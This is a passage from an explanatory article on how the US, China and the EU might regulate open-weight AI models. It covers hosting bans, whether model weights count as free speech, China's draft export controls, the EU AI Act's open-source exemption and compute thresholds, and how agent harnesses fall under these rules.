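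MacCarthy wants the government to act through the companies that host models. If a model failed its safety review, a ban could apply to Hugging Face and to cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Some people would still find copies, but MacCarthy argues that gun control can likewise improve public safety even though some criminals keep their guns. The AI reporter Tony Peng objects that weights spread worldwide within minutes, so a ban would stop only legitimate American users.

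A ban would be much more effective against large models than small ones. Kimi K3 needs an expensive server, so closing American clouds to it would be an obstacle for a small criminal group, though the group could rent servers abroad or break into someone else's machines. A 30-billion-parameter model can run on a good laptop, so a ban would hardly hinder anyone who already had the file.

A ban that covered ordinary users would raise harder questions. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) asks whether a ban could be implemented at all. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, asks how it would apply to a company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, to an American startup's improved version, or to a derivative hosted in Europe. Cursor's Composer 2, built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, is an example of the second case. Banning it would punish an American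 company, but exempting it would let others avoid the ban by training a Chinese model further.

Just Security argues that ending open-weight development in the United States would not slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models.

### Whether weights are protected speech

American law makes it especially hard to stop a publication in advance. Courts usually presume that a rule requiring official permission to publish, called a prior restraint, is unconstitutional if it applies to speech, so whether the government could impose such a rule on model weights depends partly on whether weights are speech.

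The closest precedents concern computer code. In the 1990s the US government used export rules to stop Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, from posting an encryption program called Snuffle. Bernstein won before a panel of appeals judges, but the full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled before the rehearing. According to an essay in the legal publication Lawfare, other courts have cited the opinion widely even though it has no legal force. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court protected source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

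That reasoning fits weights poorly, since nobody explains an idea to a colleague by showing them billions of numbers. The counterargument in a different Lawfare essay is that language models are made from human expression and model it, so they have a claim to the strongest protection. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which fought the encryption controls, also applies its old principle, that code is speech, to AI models.

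Even if developers won a ruling that model weights are speech, a government might still be able to restrict their release. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did. A government could make the same argument about a model that writes exploits.

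*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the US Constitution probably does not protect weights themselves, but that restricting their open release would still be a prior restraint. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends that, because the law is unclear, any licensing system include free-speech protections from the start. In film censorship cases, courts have required a short deadline for the censor's decision, quick review by a judge, and a justification from the censor for any refusal. A licensing system for weights could include all three. The confidential letter that forced Anthropic to withdraw its models in June included none of these protections.

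Purchasing rules and chip controls raise fewer of these problems because they do not stop anyone from publishing. The government has a weaker case when it tries to stop a developer from posting a file.

### China's draft export controls

China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October, including technologies for models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Deploying a restricted model abroad would count as an export, so a developer might need permission to install one on a server in Frankfurt. Letting foreigners use the model through a website, app or API would not count as an export. By contrast, the US Commerce Department's June order treated foreigners' use of Anthropic's hosted models as an export.

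Technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, so the weights of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro should stay free to use and share. New open-source exports of listed technology would need a licence, but through a simplified procedure. How much this restricts new releases depends largely on whether officials treat that procedure as a quick form or a full security review.

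The rules are still a draft. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The draft has not stopped all major releases. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, 19 days after the proposal.

Beijing has reasons both to allow open weights and to restrict them. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes China's strategy as giving the weights away, selling the products around them and owning the resulting dependency. Strict licensing would weaken that strategy. But the ministry says the controls are partly meant to prevent misuse, and Uren had already doubted in July that a government so concerned with order would let companies publish dangerous models for long.

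### The EU's partial exemption

The EU's AI Act applies to developers anywhere in the world who put a general-purpose model on the European market, even if they publish it for free. It normally requires them to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a policy on copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two requirements if they also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use.

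The exemption requires an open licence. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in 2025, a licence does not qualify if it limits the number of users or requires a separate agreement for some commercial uses. Kimi K3's licence probably does not qualify, but the Apache licence of gpt-oss does.

The exemption also ends when a model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations. A common estimate of the total is six times the number of parameters used per token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so it would cross the line at about 16 trillion tokens:

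6 × 104 billion × 16 trillion ≈ 10^25

Moonshot trained Kimi K2, which is smaller than K3, on 15.5 trillion tokens, so K3 very probably crosses the training compute threshold. The larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million chip-hours to train. At a typical 400 trillion calculations per second per chip, that is about 3 × 10^24 calculations, under a third of the threshold.

A developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has crossed the threshold or will cross it, which can happen during training. It must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The duty to protect against theft and the Commission's power to order a developer to withdraw a model from the market have little effect once the weights are published.

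Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model also becomes responsible as a developer if its own training uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Cursor's training of Composer 2 used about three times the original amount, so Cursor would be responsible as a developer if Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model. American officials have been less clear about derivatives of Chinese models.

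Of the three approaches, the EU's is closest to what Amodei and MacCarthy want, because powerful models must be tested whether or not their weights are open. But developers do most of the testing themselves, and the computing threshold for testing is a crude guide to danger, since a small model trained specifically on hacking could fall below it.

### Which act triggers each rule

| Rule | Act that triggers it | Open weights | Status in December 2026 |
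|---|---|---|---|
| US testing framework | Preparing to release a leading closed model | Left out | Voluntary and unpublished |
| US proposals on Chinese models | Mainly hosting, government use, or dealing with the developer | The target | Set aside for now |
| China's export controls | Sending listed technology abroad, including by publishing it | Simplified licence; exempt once public | Draft, with advance registration |
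| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Putting a model on the market; heavy training adds duties | Partly exempt below the systemic-risk line | In force |

Community-built harnesses such as OpenClaw are mostly outside these rules. As far as is known, the American framework does not cover software that only calls a model. OpenClaw, OpenCode and Cline, another open coding agent, still signed the July letter. They had good reason to, since a ban on hosting Chinese models would remove some of the cheapest models their users can connect, even though it would not affect the harnesses' own code.

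China's draft names agent technologies, so it might affect a Chinese company that wants to sell a private harness abroad. Harness code that is already public would be exempt.

Under the EU's AI Act, a harness connected to a model can count as an AI system. The Act exempts free and open-source systems unless they fall under its bans, high-risk rules or transparency rules. A company that used OpenClaw to screen job applicants would fall under the high-risk rules, which start to apply in December 2027. The transparency rules require developers to design their systems so that people know when they are dealing with AI. This could cover an agent that emails strangers, but it is unclear whether releasing a free community project counts as putting a product on the market. People who run an agent for purely personal purposes have no duties as users under the Act, so it would probably not have applied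 to an operator like MJ Rathbun's.
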